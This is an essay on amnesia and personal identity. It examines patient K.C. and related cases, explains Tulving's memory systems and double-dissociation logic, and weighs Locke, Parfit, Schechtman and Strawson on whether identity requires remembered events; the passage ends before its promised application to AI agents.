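# Which Memory Systems Carry Identity: Evidence from Amnesia and Its Application to AI Agents

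## Kinds of memory and kinds of identity

Amnesia is a serious but rarely total loss of memory, usually caused by brain injury or disease. Someone who cannot say what happened at breakfast may still speak fluently, know the capital of France and play the piano. Psychologists explain such cases by dividing memory into several systems that can be damaged separately. Many philosophers since John Locke in the seventeenth century have held that memory makes someone the same person over time. If there are several kinds of memory, their claim becomes several claims, one for each kind, and patients who have lost one kind and kept the others provide some of the best evidence about which of these claims are true. AI agents (programs that use a trained model to carry out tasks over many steps) raise a related question, because their builders can store past conversations, saved facts and trained abilities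 separately and delete any one of them.

### Four kinds of memory

A person playing gin rummy uses four kinds of memory. Working memory holds a small amount of information for a few seconds while a person uses it. The player relies on it to keep in mind the card her friend has just thrown away as she decides whether to pick it up. Semantic memory is knowledge of facts and concepts, held without recalling when or where it was learned. She knows that a run needs three cards of one suit and that a king counts ten, but not when she learned either. Procedural memory stores learned skills and habits, which show in performance and not in recall, and it lets her shuffle and deal without thinking. Episodic memory is memory of particular events that a person lived through and recalls as having happened to them at a time and place. She uses it when she remembers that last Tuesday, at this same table,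 her friend held on to his queens all evening and lost.

Schacter (1983), in *Amnesia Observed*, chose golf for much the same reason. A golfer needs episodic memory to find the ball and count the strokes, semantic memory for the rules and etiquette, and procedural memory for the swing. Schacter played two rounds with a man who had Alzheimer's disease. The man hit the ball straight and chose his clubs almost faultlessly, but on five holes he teed up a second time because he had forgotten that he had already played his shot.

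Semantic memory also holds facts about its owner, which psychologists call personal semantics. These facts are easy to confuse with episodic memories. Klein and Nichols (2012), in *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity*, give the example of knowing where one was born, which nobody knows by reliving the birth. They distinguish such facts from trait self-knowledge, the stored summaries of what one is like ("usually stubborn"), because brain damage can impair one and spare the other.

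The terms "episodic" and "semantic" became established in psychology because of a conference in Pittsburgh in March 1971. The psychologist Endel Tulving heard three papers there on "semantic memory", a phrase the speakers had borrowed from an unpublished doctoral thesis. He realized that they meant a different kind of memory from the one psychologists had studied since Hermann Ebbinghaus's work of 1885, and that the kind Ebbinghaus studied needed its own name. "Event memory" was taken, so he adapted "episodic" from a book that used the term "nonepisodic memory". Tulving's chapter on the distinction was published in 1972. He later called the distinction "not at all original", since philosophers and people who studied memory disorders had long said similar things.

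In 1972 Tulving distinguished episodic from semantic memory as two kinds of information, personal events and general knowledge. By 1983 he had come to think that two separable systems lay behind the distinction. In what *Episodic Memory* (Tulving, 2002) calls a confession, he also said that the standard experiments, in which people study a list of words and then take a test on it, had not measured episodic memory. Researchers asked people what was on the list but hardly ever where or when they had seen a word. They also took a correct answer as proof that the person remembered seeing the word, when she might simply have known that it was on the list.

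That difference between remembering and knowing led Tulving (1985), in *Memory and Consciousness*, to match each memory system with a form of consciousness. Procedural memory goes with "anoetic" consciousness, which is limited to the present situation, and semantic memory with "noetic" consciousness, an awareness of facts about the world. Episodic memory goes with "autonoetic", or self-knowing, consciousness, an awareness of oneself as re-living a past event or, in Tulving's wider use, pre-living a future one.

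In 1980, Neal Cohen and Larry Squire divided memory differently from Tulving. Their category of declarative memory covers whatever a person can bring to mind and state, so it includes both episodic and semantic memory. The other category, which Squire later called non-declarative, covers memory that shows only in behaviour. It includes skills, habits and much emotional learning, which is a lasting change in feeling, liking or avoidance that past events produce whether or not the person remembers them.

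Researchers still disagree about how to classify memory. *Memory and Self* counts five long-term systems. Renoult and Rugg (2020), in *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*, stress that Tulving always thought episodic and semantic memory depended on each other. De Brigard, in *Episodic memory without autonoetic consciousness*, denies that remembering an event requires the special awareness Tulving described. Whichever classification is right, it matters that Tulving defined a memory system as a set of smaller components, some of them shared with other systems, and that hardly any task depends on one system alone. A correct answer therefore doesn't show which system produced it. A man asked where he spent last summer may relive an afternoon on the beach, or he may just know that he was in Portugal. For the same reason, a patient's ability to recite his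 life story doesn't show that he remembers any of it.

### What one patient can prove

*The problem with amnesia* (Morton, 1985) defines anterograde amnesia as the inability to remember current events and retrograde amnesia as the loss of events from some years before the condition began. For example, a woman who injures her brain in June 2015 has anterograde amnesia if she cannot retain a conversation she has that July, and retrograde amnesia if she cannot remember her 2012 wedding. Many patients have both. Cases of episodic amnesia are the most informative for questions of identity, because the person loses memory for lived events across the whole of life but keeps much factual knowledge, as the Canadian patient K.C. did.

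When a patient loses one ability and keeps another, neuropsychologists call it a dissociation. A dissociation alone doesn't show that the two abilities rely on separate systems, because one task may just be harder than the other. Davies's *Double Dissociation* discusses at length the work of the psychologist Tim Shallice, who gives the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Nobody would infer from this that the brain has separate systems for reading common and rare words.

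Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a better test in 1955. It compares two patients with damage in different places, one who fails the first task but passes the second and another who does the reverse. Difficulty alone cannot easily explain this pattern, called a double dissociation, because each task would have to be harder than the other.

However, Shallice showed that damage to a single system can look like a double dissociation. In an example with invented numbers, a test of events and a test of facts both depend on one system, of which patient A has 70 percent left and patient B has 20 percent. Scores on the facts test fall in proportion to the damage, so A gets 70 and B gets 20. Scores on the events test fall only slightly with mild damage but sharply with severe damage, so A gets 95 and B gets 5. A does better on events than on facts and B does the reverse, but B scores lower than A on both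 tests. Shallice's remedy is to compare the patients with each other and require a crossover, in which A scores higher than B on events and B scores higher than A on facts. A single system cannot produce that result as long as having more of it left never lowers a score, because the patient with more left will do at least as well on both tests.

A crossover still doesn't prove that two systems are separate. One patient may have a blind patch nine degrees from the centre of gaze and another a blind patch at fifteen degrees. Together they form a double dissociation, yet the cells that serve the two patches are not separate faculties. Computer models of brain networks can also produce double dissociations without having separate parts. *Systemic neuropsychology* uses this point to criticise the older practice. Chater concludes that double dissociation cannot, as a general principle, reliably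 reveal how the mind is organised. Davies's reply seems right to the extent that nobody should have expected a proof. Separate systems are often the best available explanation of a crossover, though a better one may turn up.

A claim of necessity is much easier to test. If the claim is that nobody can do one thing without another, a single exception refutes it, however unusual the person. In the 1960s the dominant view was that information entered long-term memory through short-term memory, so damage to short-term memory had to impair long-term learning. Then Elizabeth Warrington found K.F., who after a head injury could repeat only the first of two digits but learned new word pairs at a normal rate. When she told Shallice, he answered that this was "theoretically impossible". They later published the case together, and the old view lost support.

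K.F.'s case showed that information can reach long-term memory without passing through the store for spoken digits. Tests on K.F. alone could not show how much uninjured people rely on this route. To generalize from one patient, neuropsychologists have to assume that all healthy minds share the same basic layout, and that damage removes parts without adding new ones. Davies calls these assumptions universality and subtractivity. They may well hold for most people but fail for a particular patient, whose brain may have been unusual before the damage. Even if both assumptions hold, a patient may have learned a new way to do an old task, in which case their performance reveals little about how other people do it. *Profound loss of general knowledge in retrograde amnesia*, a study of an artist who lost knowledge of almost every kind, acknowledges that other patients with similar damage may turn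 out to have lost much less.

One patient who has a sense of self but no episodic memory would disprove the claim that nobody can have a sense of self without episodic memory, provided that the patient's memory is lost and not just weakened. Episodic memory could still contribute most to the sense of self in everyone else.

### Five things "identity" can mean

Families often say after a brain injury that the patient is "not the same person". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* points out, the remark presupposes that one person was there before and after, and means that he has changed in some important way. Hardly anyone means literally that the earlier person has ceased to exist and been replaced by someone else. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) likewise warns that everyday talk of identity is usually about character or personality. It helps to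 distinguish five meanings of "identity".

- Numerical identity is being one and the same individual at two times. Identical twins are very alike and are two individuals. A girl and the old woman she becomes may have little in common, and they are one.
- Felt continuity is a person's own sense of having existed in the past and going on into the future. Klein and Nichols are careful to separate this sense from identity itself, since someone could have the feeling and be wrong, or lack it and still be the same individual.
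- Self-knowledge is knowing the facts of one's life and what one is like.
- Character is a person's stable dispositions, values and ways of treating others, whether or not he could describe them correctly.
- Standing as a responsible agent is being someone whom others can rightly hold to a promise, or blame or thank for what he did earlier.

Suppose Tom, a patient man, borrows £500 from his neighbour in March and insults her in the same week. In April a car hits him, and he wakes with no memory of any event in his life. He tells his doctors that he has no feeling of having existed before the accident. He knows his name, his job and his address. He still describes himself as patient, but he now loses his temper several times a day. His wife, his bank and his neighbour all take him to be the man who borrowed the money, so in their eyes his numerical identity is intact. He has lost felt continuity.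 His self-knowledge is accurate on the facts but out of date on his temper, because his character has changed. He is still responsible for repaying the £500, but reasonable people would disagree about whether his neighbour should go on blaming him for an insult he cannot remember.

The philosophers Eric Olson and David Shoemaker hold that numerical identity is irrelevant to moral responsibility, which may depend on psychological ties instead. Gurba (2023) disagrees, arguing in *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?* that any account of what keeps us in existence has ethical consequences.

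Philosophers call the best-known account of numerical identity based on episodic memory Locke's memory criterion, although it is uncertain whether Locke held it in this form. On this criterion, a past person is you if and only if you can now remember an experience she had then, and a future person is you if and only if she can then remember an experience you are having now. Forgetting creates a problem for this criterion. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a student pays a library fine, remembers it as a middle-aged lawyer, and in old age remembers her law career but nothing of her youth. By the criterion, the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, but the old woman is not the student. This is impossible because identity is transitive. Allowing chains of overlapping memories solves this problem, but not the problem of dreamless sleep, from which nobody remembers anything.

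Most philosophers who have written on the subject since the early twentieth century therefore favour a view that includes more than memory. Remembering is only one way an earlier mental state can cause a later one. Beliefs, preferences and intentions also persist from one day to the next. On the psychological-continuity view, a person at one time is the same individual as someone at another time if overlapping chains of such causal connections link their mental states. Other philosophers, including Olson, hold that identity over time depends on the body or the living organism and not on psychology.

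Whether Tom is numerically the same person after his accident depends on which of these views is correct. If the memory criterion is applied strictly, the man who borrowed the money no longer exists. On the psychological-continuity view he very probably still exists, because so many of his beliefs and abilities survived, and on the bodily view he certainly does. No memory test can settle which view is correct, but patients' cases can show what each one implies, and anyone who holds a view on which a living husband counts as dead needs to defend that result. The other senses of identity are easier to test. Doctors can ask a patient whether he feels that he has a past, compare his account of himself with his family's, and watch how he treats people. Responsibility can be tested only in part, because it depends both on what the patient can still do and on what others think fair.

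The same five questions apply to each kind of memory. If a person loses that kind but keeps the others, is he still the same individual? Does he feel that he has a past and a future? Does he know what he is like? Does he treat people as he used to? Can others fairly hold him responsible for what he did before the loss?

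## Patient K.C.: facts and skills without one remembered event

Kent Cochrane, whom researchers called K.C. in print, could not remember a single event from any period of his life. He still knew many facts about it, and he could play the piano and chess. In October 1981, when he was 30, he rode his motorcycle off the road on the way home from work. Surgeons removed a blood clot from the left side of his head, and he was unconscious for about three days. After a week he seemed to recognize his mother. He went home to his parents in July 1982, and psychologists in Toronto tested him repeatedly from 1983 until his death in 2014.

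Tulving, Schacter and colleagues (1988), in *Priming of Semantic Autobiographical Knowledge*, collected stories of memorable events in K.C.'s life from his family and friends and questioned him about them repeatedly. He once broke his shoulder in a bar fight two hours from Toronto and rode his motorcycle home with the injury. In 1979 a freight train carrying deadly chemicals derailed near his house, and 240,000 people had to leave the area for a week. He remembered none of these events. Ordinary forgetting is not a plausible explanation, since his friends had no trouble remembering what they had done with him. Other patients with severe retrograde amnesia could at least describe a few incidents from some part of their lives.

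His intelligence was normal, with an IQ of 99 in 2003. He copied a complicated line drawing perfectly, scoring 36 out of 36, but scored zero when he had to draw it from memory after a delay. When he had to pick out words he had recently seen, he got 26 out of 50 right, and with faces he got 25, the score expected from guessing.

A 2005 review of the case by Shayna Rosenbaum and colleagues describes how K.C. relied on notes and fixed routines to manage from day to day. He could play hearts and bridge because his short-term memory was good enough to last through a hand. He also worked at a library, where he sorted books by the Dewey system, which numbers books by subject, but after five years there he could not recall the library's floor plan.

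### Knowing a life without remembering it

The Autobiographical Memory Interview compares memory for events with knowledge of personal facts from childhood, early adult life and recent life. For each period, the patient describes three incidents, and the examiner gives each up to three points, depending on how specific it is and whether the patient can say when and where it happened. The patient also answers questions about facts, such as old addresses and the names of schools and teachers, for up to 21 points per period. *Memory as Social Glue* (Davidson, Drouin et al., 2012) reports K.C.'s scores alongside those of D.A., a man of the same age who became amnesic in 1993 after a viral infection of the brain.

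| Period | K.C., events (of 9) | D.A., events (of 9) | K.C., facts (of 21) | D.A., facts (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood | 2 | 7 | 16 | 17.5 |
| Early adult life | 3 | 6 | 13.5 | 21 |
| Recent life | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |

K.C.'s few points for events don't mean that he relived anything, because a vague answer can earn a point. He did better on facts than on events, but that doesn't prove much because the questions about facts may be easier. The comparison with D.A. is more useful, because the two men knew almost equally many facts about their childhoods, yet D.A. scored 7 for childhood events and K.C. scored 2. This suggests that K.C. wasn't failing on events merely because he knew too little about the period. The scores still don't show the crossover that Shallice required for a double dissociation, because D.A. did better than K.C. on everything.

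K.C.'s score for facts also drops from 16 in childhood to 8 in recent life. The "recent life" part of the test covered the years after his accident, when he could learn very little, but his knowledge of earlier years had gaps too. He could draw a floor plan of the house where he had lived until he was nine, but he didn't know which room had been his. He could find the family's summer cottage on a map of Ontario, but he placed the factory where he used to work about eight kilometres too close to home. He said "It looks like an office" when Tulving and colleagues showed him a photograph of his old office at the factory. He also didn't recognize the college he had attended for three years.

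His knowledge of places was similarly patchy. He could arrange the streets of his own neighbourhood correctly and choose the shortest route when one was blocked, but he couldn't distinguish photographs of houses he had often visited from photographs of strangers' houses. He also had trouble telling familiar fairy tales in detail. K.C. lost all of his episodic memory, as far as anyone could tell, but he also lost parts of his semantic memory, so it is a simplification to say that his semantic memory was spared.

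Some facts he seemed to have lost came back. Over four weekly sessions, Tulving and colleagues read him eleven technical terms from his old job at the factory, mixed with four he could never have known. In the first session he said that five of the eleven were familiar. From the second session on he recognized all eleven and could define up to ten. By the fourth session the four unknown terms sounded familiar too, presumably because he had heard them several times, but he could never define any of them. Hearing those terms repeatedly had not taught him what they meant, so his correct definitions of the factory terms must have come from knowledge he had before the accident.

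The same thing happened with people. When the researchers first named the man who had been his closest friend at work, K.C. thought for 17 seconds and answered, "The name sounds familiar." A week later he immediately said that they had worked together and where. Some of this may have been new learning, since the researchers had spent hours asking him about the factory. But they had also described real events from his life to him in every session, and none of those events ever became familiar to him.

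K.C. recovered facts about himself that he could reason from, much as he might have reasoned about somebody else. The researchers showed him an inspection report that he had filled in by hand in 1980. At first he didn't recognize the writing. In the third session they asked who would have written such a report, and he said, "I might have," because "these were the things I worked with." They also showed him a photograph of himself adjusting a large machine. He was visibly amused, but he had no idea what he was doing in it or why anyone had taken it.

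The answers K.C. worked out from facts could easily pass for memories. His brother drowned in 1975, and when asked for the saddest moment of his life, K.C. said, "When my brother died." But he could recall nothing of the circumstances, and Tulving and colleagues concluded that he had inferred the answer from knowing that his brother had died and that such a death is sad. He could not answer when he had no fact to work from. For example, he had been a keen reader, but he could never name the most interesting book he had read.

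The 2005 review likewise describes his brother's death as a bare fact for K.C. He could still respond to news when he heard it, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 were new to him each time somebody told him about them. He responded to good news too. In an interview that New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) carried after K.C.'s death, Rosenbaum recalled that K.C. was "blown away" when researchers pointed out how much he had contributed to the study of memory.

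### A quieter man

K.C.'s personality changed after the accident, although summaries of the case sometimes give the impression that only his memory did. Before the accident, according to Rosenbaum and Moscovitch, his family and friends knew him as the ringleader in mischief. He spent late nights in bars and travelled to Mardi Gras with his fraternity brothers. The 2005 review describes a gregarious thrill-seeker who became soft-spoken and tranquil, and by 2012 K.C. described his earlier self in much the same terms.

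"Tranquil" may be too generous a description of K.C. The neurologist who examined him in December 1986 noted marked apathy, little show of emotion and a general indifference to his surroundings. K.C. hardly ever began an activity unless somebody suggested it, and he rarely started a conversation. He did not become restless when left alone for a long time. He seldom complained, and when asked, he said his life was good.

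According to the 2005 review, K.C. kept his tastes, sense of humour and courtesy, along with his skills and much of his knowledge. He could still work out what other people were thinking and feeling as well as healthy volunteers could, and he could weigh a small reward now against a larger one later. He even learned a little about what he was like after the accident. These findings call for some caution because nobody tested his personality before 1981. The evidence for both what changed and what lasted depends on how he and the people around him described him as a much younger man.

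Researchers also tested his appetite for risk, but only after the accident. In the Toronto Gambling Task, a computer deals up to five cards, and the player can stop it at any point. He wins if his hand includes the winning card, and he wins more if he holds fewer cards. In a second version, he starts with five cards and loses them one at a time. A risk-taker stops with very few cards in both versions, while an impulsive player stops at the first chance. K.C. did neither, and preferred to hold three or more cards in both versions. He also took no unusual risks in another test, which offered him a choice between a smaller, certain reward and a larger, uncertain one. These results fit the quiet man he had become, but we can't know how he would have played before the accident, when he was a thrill-seeker.

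Losing his memories might have contributed to K.C. becoming quiet, because a man who can't recall last night's party or imagine next weekend's has less reason to look for one. But the accident damaged far more than his memory, and some of that damage was in brain areas that could explain the change without amnesia.

### What the autopsy found

K.C. died on March 30, 2014, aged 62, and his family gave his brain to science. In *Neuropathology of a remarkable case of memory impairment informs human memory*, Gao, Keith and colleagues (2020) scanned the brain and then examined its tissue under a microscope. They compared the brain's size with measurements from 22 healthy people of about the same age, after allowing for shrinkage from preservation. The hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe that is essential for forming new memories of events, was 83 percent smaller than normal on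 the left and 91 percent smaller on the right. The front two-thirds of the right hippocampus had disappeared.

The damage extended well beyond the hippocampus. About 70 percent of the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, which connects the hippocampus with the rest of the cortex, was missing on both sides. Tissue had died in an area about five centimetres long in the left frontal lobe, another of about three centimetres at the back of the left hemisphere, and parts of the left thalamus. The orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes and is involved in emotion and decision-making, had a small bruise on the left and a larger one on the right. Gao and colleagues found no sign of Alzheimer's disease, or of the degenerative disease that repeated blows to the head can cause, so a second illness probably didn't contribute to his symptoms.

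When injuries are this widespread, a patient's preserved abilities are more informative than his deficits. If K.C. could play chess with almost no hippocampus, playing chess doesn't require an intact one. The remnant could conceivably have helped, but experiments on rodents suggest that once about 60 percent of the hippocampus is damaged, the rest no longer supports memory, and K.C. had lost much more than that. His deficits are harder to interpret because, as Gao and colleagues warn, matching any one of them to a particular injury is difficult and perhaps impossible.

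That applies especially to his personality. Tulving and colleagues had already listed his lack of initiative among the classic signs of frontal-lobe damage, along with trouble planning and a very poor score when he had to produce words beginning with a given letter. Frontal-lobe damage seems the most likely explanation for at least part of his apathy. Scans during his lifetime had also shown severe shrinkage of the left amygdala, a structure important for emotion, and damage there might have flattened his feelings. His autopsy weakened that explanation, because it found most of the tissue in both amygdalas preserved. The left one was 47 percent of the average size in healthy people and the right one 57 percent, but healthy people vary so much that neither difference was statistically significant.

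K.C.'s answers to moral dilemmas may not have been caused by his amnesia. When he had to decide whether to harm one person to help many, he nearly always favoured the many, and gave that as his reason. Other patients with episodic amnesia didn't share his extreme preference, and some leaned the other way, so his case doesn't show that people need episodic memory to feel concern for the individual victim. Gao and colleagues think that his orbitofrontal injury, alone or combined with his memory loss, may explain the preference. He may also have reasoned this way before the accident.

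D.A.'s case is another reason to doubt that memory loss explains the change in K.C.'s character. D.A. also had severe amnesia, and his infection had damaged the hippocampus, the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex, yet he remained warm, gregarious and funny, and used jokes to cover for his poor memory. So severe amnesia doesn't always make an outgoing person withdrawn. Memory loss could still have contributed to K.C.'s change, because D.A. remembered much more of his early life than K.C. did. D.A.'s case also counts against orbitofrontal damage as the whole explanation. The safest conclusion is that K.C.'s character changed for several reasons, and that nobody can say how much his memory loss contributed.

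### Friends and family after amnesia

The change in K.C. also makes it hard to explain what happened to his social life. Before the accident he had, by all accounts, a large circle of friends. Three decades after it, Davidson and colleagues studied his relationships and those of D.A. and a young woman called H.C. H.C. had never developed normal episodic memory, probably because she was short of oxygen at a week old. The researchers asked who each of them talked to about important matters, how close they were and how often they spoke. K.C.'s mother and D.A.'s wife answered for the two men, and H.C. answered for herself. Healthy people of similar age and the same sex answered the same questions.

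K.C. had five close relationships and D.A. had six. The healthy men in the comparison group averaged nearly ten but ranged from two to 22, so neither patient's number was unusual. Four of K.C.'s five were with family. He had made no new close friends since 1981, while the healthy men had made about five on average over the same years. That difference was not statistically significant, since some of the healthy men had also made none. The clearest result was that both patients had the lowest possible score for visiting neighbours, volunteering and going to religious or social groups, although each went to weekly activities for people with brain injuries.

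H.C. had done better. She had seven close relationships, including two outside her family, one of them with her fiancé. An earlier study described Angie, a woman with dense amnesia who married after her injury. So people can form close relationships without normal episodic memory. Davidson and colleagues nevertheless suggest that episodic memory works as "social glue", helping people make friends faster and keep them longer. That is plausible, because someone who forgets being told that a friend's father has died may ask after him and make the conversation awkward.

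Their study can't show how much of K.C.'s isolation came from his amnesia. They point out that personality, injury to the frontal lobes or amygdala, motivation and the opportunity to meet people could all matter. H.C. was cheerful and talkative, and her family had always encouraged her to go out. They had never known her with a normal memory, so they didn't miss an earlier H.C. K.C.'s old friends had lost a companion who remembered their motorcycle trips, but also the one who used to start the mischief. One of them still visited him every year. When Rosenbaum asked K.C. whether he was lonely, he said no.

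## Whether being the same person requires remembered events

Several famous statements about memory and the self, taken literally, imply that K.C., who could remember no event from his life, had lost his self. The philosophers and scientists who made these statements did not all mean the same thing.

### Versions of the claim

Locke wrote that a person's identity reaches as far back as "this consciousness can be extended backwards to any past action or thought". Klein (2012) explains in *The sense of diachronic personal identity* that most readers take Locke to mean what psychologists now call episodic memory. That reading gives the memory criterion of numerical identity.

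Klein also quotes a modern version from the neuroscientists Larry Squire and Eric Kandel, who wrote in 1999 that "memory is the glue that binds our mental life". They added that people who lose their memory, as in Alzheimer's disease, lose their connection with themselves and with others. But Alzheimer's disease eventually destroys language, reasoning and general knowledge too, so it is weak evidence about what happens when someone loses only remembered events.

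Tulving made a narrower claim, about awareness. Someone without autonoetic awareness may know that he went to school, but on Tulving's account he cannot be aware of himself as the boy who sat in the classroom.

The neurologist Oliver Sacks came close to saying that one of his patients had no self left. In *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985), he describes Jimmie G., a former sailor with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking. When they met in 1975, Jimmie was 49 but believed he was 19 and the year was 1945. Sacks thought of him as a man with no past or future, and asked the nuns who looked after him whether Jimmie had lost his soul. They told Sacks to watch him in chapel, where Jimmie was so absorbed in the service that he no longer seemed lost. Jimmie is a poor example of a life without remembered events, because he had lost the thirty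 years since 1945 but still talked vividly about his schooldays and the navy.

In *A Preliminary Case for Amnesic Selves* (2012), the philosopher Carl Craver gave a common form to arguments that selfhood requires episodic memory. In these arguments, episodic memory is necessary for some capacity, and that capacity is necessary for being a self in some sense. Tulving takes the capacity to be awareness of oneself in the past, which felt continuity depends on. On the usual reading of Locke, numerical identity depends on the capacity to remember what one did. A critic can look for a patient who has the capacity without episodic memory, or argue that someone could lack the capacity and still be a self.

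Klein disputes the claim that people need remembered events to feel that they have gone on existing. He cites patients who have lost access to every remembered event and still seem to have that feeling. One of them, D.B., was 79 and could not recollect anything he had done or experienced. One genuine case would refute the claim. However, much of the evidence on D.B. concerns what he knew about his own personality, and a man could know that he is stubborn without feeling that he has gone on existing.

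### Craver's argument from causes

A patient's feelings cannot refute Locke's version, because it is about numerical identity, that is, whether someone is one and the same person over time. Craver's argument against it starts from a correction that Locke's followers had to make.

A memory theory of identity needs to separate real memories from delusions. In *Personal identity and mental time travel*, the philosopher Marya Schechtman (2024) gives the example of a man who sincerely says that he remembers leading the Norman army at the Battle of Hastings. Nobody concludes that he is William the Conqueror, because he only seems to remember the battle. The obvious way to exclude him is to require that a real memory be of something that happened to the person remembering it. But this makes the theory circular, because it then relies on identity to define the memories that are supposed to explain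 identity. Joseph Butler raised this objection in 1736.

Later philosophers avoided the circularity with the idea of quasi-memory. A person has a quasi-memory when they seem to remember an experience and that experience, whether their own or someone else's, caused the apparent memory in the right way. Ordinary memories are quasi-memories of one's own experiences. The man who talks about Hastings has no quasi-memory of the battle, because nothing William experienced there caused the man's mental picture of it in the right way.

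The repaired theory requires a causal connection between an earlier mental state and a later one, where the original required memory. Craver points out that remembering is only one such connection. A woman who decides on Monday to leave her job and hands in her notice on Friday is acting on an earlier intention. She may still love a song she first heard at fifteen, believe what her chemistry teacher told her and know how to swim. If causal connections make her the same person, all of these should count.

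People with amnesia keep many of these connections. K.C. could still play chess and the piano, and he kept his sense of humour. So a theory that originally required remembered events no longer gives a reason to deny that he was the same man.

A defender of the memory view could answer that a quasi-memory is not only caused by the earlier experience but also represents it, often with images and feelings, whereas swimming doesn't represent the swimming lesson. This is a fair point, and Craver's argument doesn't prove that a causal connection without representation is enough. But the defender would still have to explain why a woman's forty-year love for her brother should connect her to her past less than a mental image of one afternoon with him.

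"Causal connection" is also too broad as it stands. A chemistry teacher's beliefs cause her pupils' beliefs, but they are not the same person as her. The theory must therefore be limited to certain causal routes, perhaps only those that run through a single brain. But K.C.'s piano playing would meet this restriction as easily as a memory of his piano lessons would have, so the restriction gives no special role to remembered events.

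Research on memory makes the defender's position even harder to maintain. As Schechtman notes, people often remember what probably happened instead of what did. If a colleague nearly always attends a meeting, for example, someone may remember her being at one she missed. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian goes further and holds that a memory can be genuine without any causal connection to the event, as long as a properly working system for constructing past episodes produced it. Other philosophers dispute this. If he is right, some ordinary memories would fail a causal test that beliefs and skills pass.

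### Counting the connections

Even if every kind of psychological connection counts, remembered events might count for more than the rest. The philosopher Derek Parfit offered a way to make this question precise in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He called two people at different times strongly connected if they share at least half as many direct psychological connections as nearly every actual person has from one day to the next. His version of the psychological-continuity view requires every link in the chain of connections to be this strong.

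Suppose an ordinary adult has 1,000 connections between Monday and Tuesday, of which 100 are remembered events and 900 are beliefs, preferences, intentions, skills and traits. Parfit's threshold is half that number, or 500. On Monday night Anna has an accident that removes only the 100 remembered events. She keeps 900 connections, well above the threshold. If the accident had also destroyed half of her other connections, she would have kept 450 and fallen below it.

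To make Anna fail through the loss of remembered events alone, each one has to count for much more than each belief or skill:

| Weight of each remembered event | Ordinary total | Threshold (half) | Anna keeps | Strongly connected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 900 | Yes |
| 5 | 1,400 | 700 | 900 | Yes |
| 9 | 1,800 | 900 | 900 | Just |
| 10 | 1,900 | 950 | 900 | No |

Whatever the numbers, Anna fails only if remembered events carry more than half of the total weight. With these numbers, each remembered event would have to count more than nine times as much as anything else.

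It is hard to see why remembered events should carry so much weight in deciding whether someone is the same person. One possible reason is that they are distinctive. Millions of people believe that Paris is in France, but only Anna remembers her tenth birthday party from where she was sitting. That seems a good reason to discount her belief about Paris, but not her grudge against her sister, the way she tells a joke or the promise she means to keep on Saturday, which are also hers alone.

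A defender would still need an argument if they gave up on weights and said that no number of other connections is enough without remembered events, because that only restates the original claim.

Nobody knows how to count connections. Playing the piano could be one connection, or one for every piece a pianist knows. Someone who counted many connections for memories and few for skills could make remembered events the majority. So the count can't prove that Anna survives, but it does show how much a defender of memory has to claim. Parfit also thought that connectedness comes in degrees and that these degrees matter. On the unweighted count, Anna on Tuesday has nine-tenths of the usual connection to Anna on Monday, which is a real loss but far from the end of her existence.

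### Does a self need a story?

Remembered events might also matter as material for the story that people tell about their lives. Sacks wrote of each person's narrative that "this narrative is us". In her 1996 book *The Constitution of Selves*, Schechtman developed a demanding version of the idea, arguing that people create their identities by forming autobiographical narratives. The story has to be essentially accurate, which rules out the man who thinks he fought at Hastings. The person must also be able to tell it, and the parts he cannot put into words belong to him less fully. This theory is mainly about which actions and experiences are truly someone's own, so a person without a story would still be the same human being.

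A life story may not require episodic memory. A man who knows where he grew up, whom he married and why he changed jobs can put those facts in order and explain how one led to another. Davis (2023), in *Do episodic & semantic autobiographical memory contribute to self-continuity?*, tested this with three amnesic men in their fifties and sixties. Their memory for events was impaired to different degrees, but their knowledge of facts about themselves was relatively preserved. In one interview they told their life stories, and in another they answered questions about whether they were still the same person. Neither their reasoning about their lives nor their sense of persisting through time differed significantly from that of 19 healthy men.

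The stories themselves differed a little. In a computer analysis of the wording, two of the three men scored lower for setting the scene, and one of those two also scored lower for talking about people and what they did. With only three patients, Davis could easily have missed a moderate difference in the interviews too. Still, the result fits the view that facts can hold a life story together, and it is more direct evidence about felt continuity than a patient's description of his own character.

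The philosopher Galen Strawson (2004), in *Against Narrativity*, rejects the demand for a story altogether. He separates four tendencies that defenders of narrative tend to run together:

- a sense that the self one is now was there in the past and will be there in the future, which he calls being Diachronic
- a habit of looking for form or pattern in one's life
- a habit of telling it as a story
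- a tendency to revise the facts without noticing

Strawson reads Schechtman's theory as requiring everything on this list except revision, and he believes that he has none of the four. He calls people who lack the sense of a lasting self "Episodic", a confusing label here because it has nothing to do with lacking episodic memory. Strawson himself remembers falling out of a boat and can still picture the water rushing up. He accepts that this happened to the human being Galen Strawson, but he has no sense that it happened to the self he now experiences himself to be.

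Strawson does not think this makes his life worse. Musicians play better because of past practice, whether or not they remember practicing, and he thinks people can develop morally in the same way. He also cites the sixteenth-century essayist Michel de Montaigne, who claimed to have one of the worst memories in the world and to be better at friendship than at anything else. People assumed such a forgetful man must be ungrateful, and Montaigne protested that they were judging his affection by his memory.

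Strawson's argument depends heavily on his own experience and on what he infers about dead writers. Montaigne's poor memory was also nothing like K.C.'s. Still, Strawson's account of the boat, if accurate, gives a reason to doubt that vivid episodic memory guarantees felt continuity. Davis's patients suggest that felt continuity can survive severe damage to episodic memory, though the two may go together in most people.

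Mackenzie and a colleague (2010) draw on a memoir by Elyn Saks, a law professor with schizophrenia, to object to Strawson's picture. They think Saks's reflections on her illness cast doubt on whether an Episodic self is coherent, and support the claim that a good life needs a narrative. Her case does suggest that a narrative can be valuable to someone whose experience repeatedly becomes fragmented, but this is compatible with Strawson's view that other people do perfectly well without one.

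Camp, in *Stories and Selves*, raises a different problem for narrative theories. An event's meaning in a story depends on what it contributes to the ending. A broken engagement is a tragedy in one novel and a lucky escape in another. Someone in the middle of her life has not reached the ending, so it is hard to see how she could already be the main character of a finished story.

### Healthy adults who cannot relive the past

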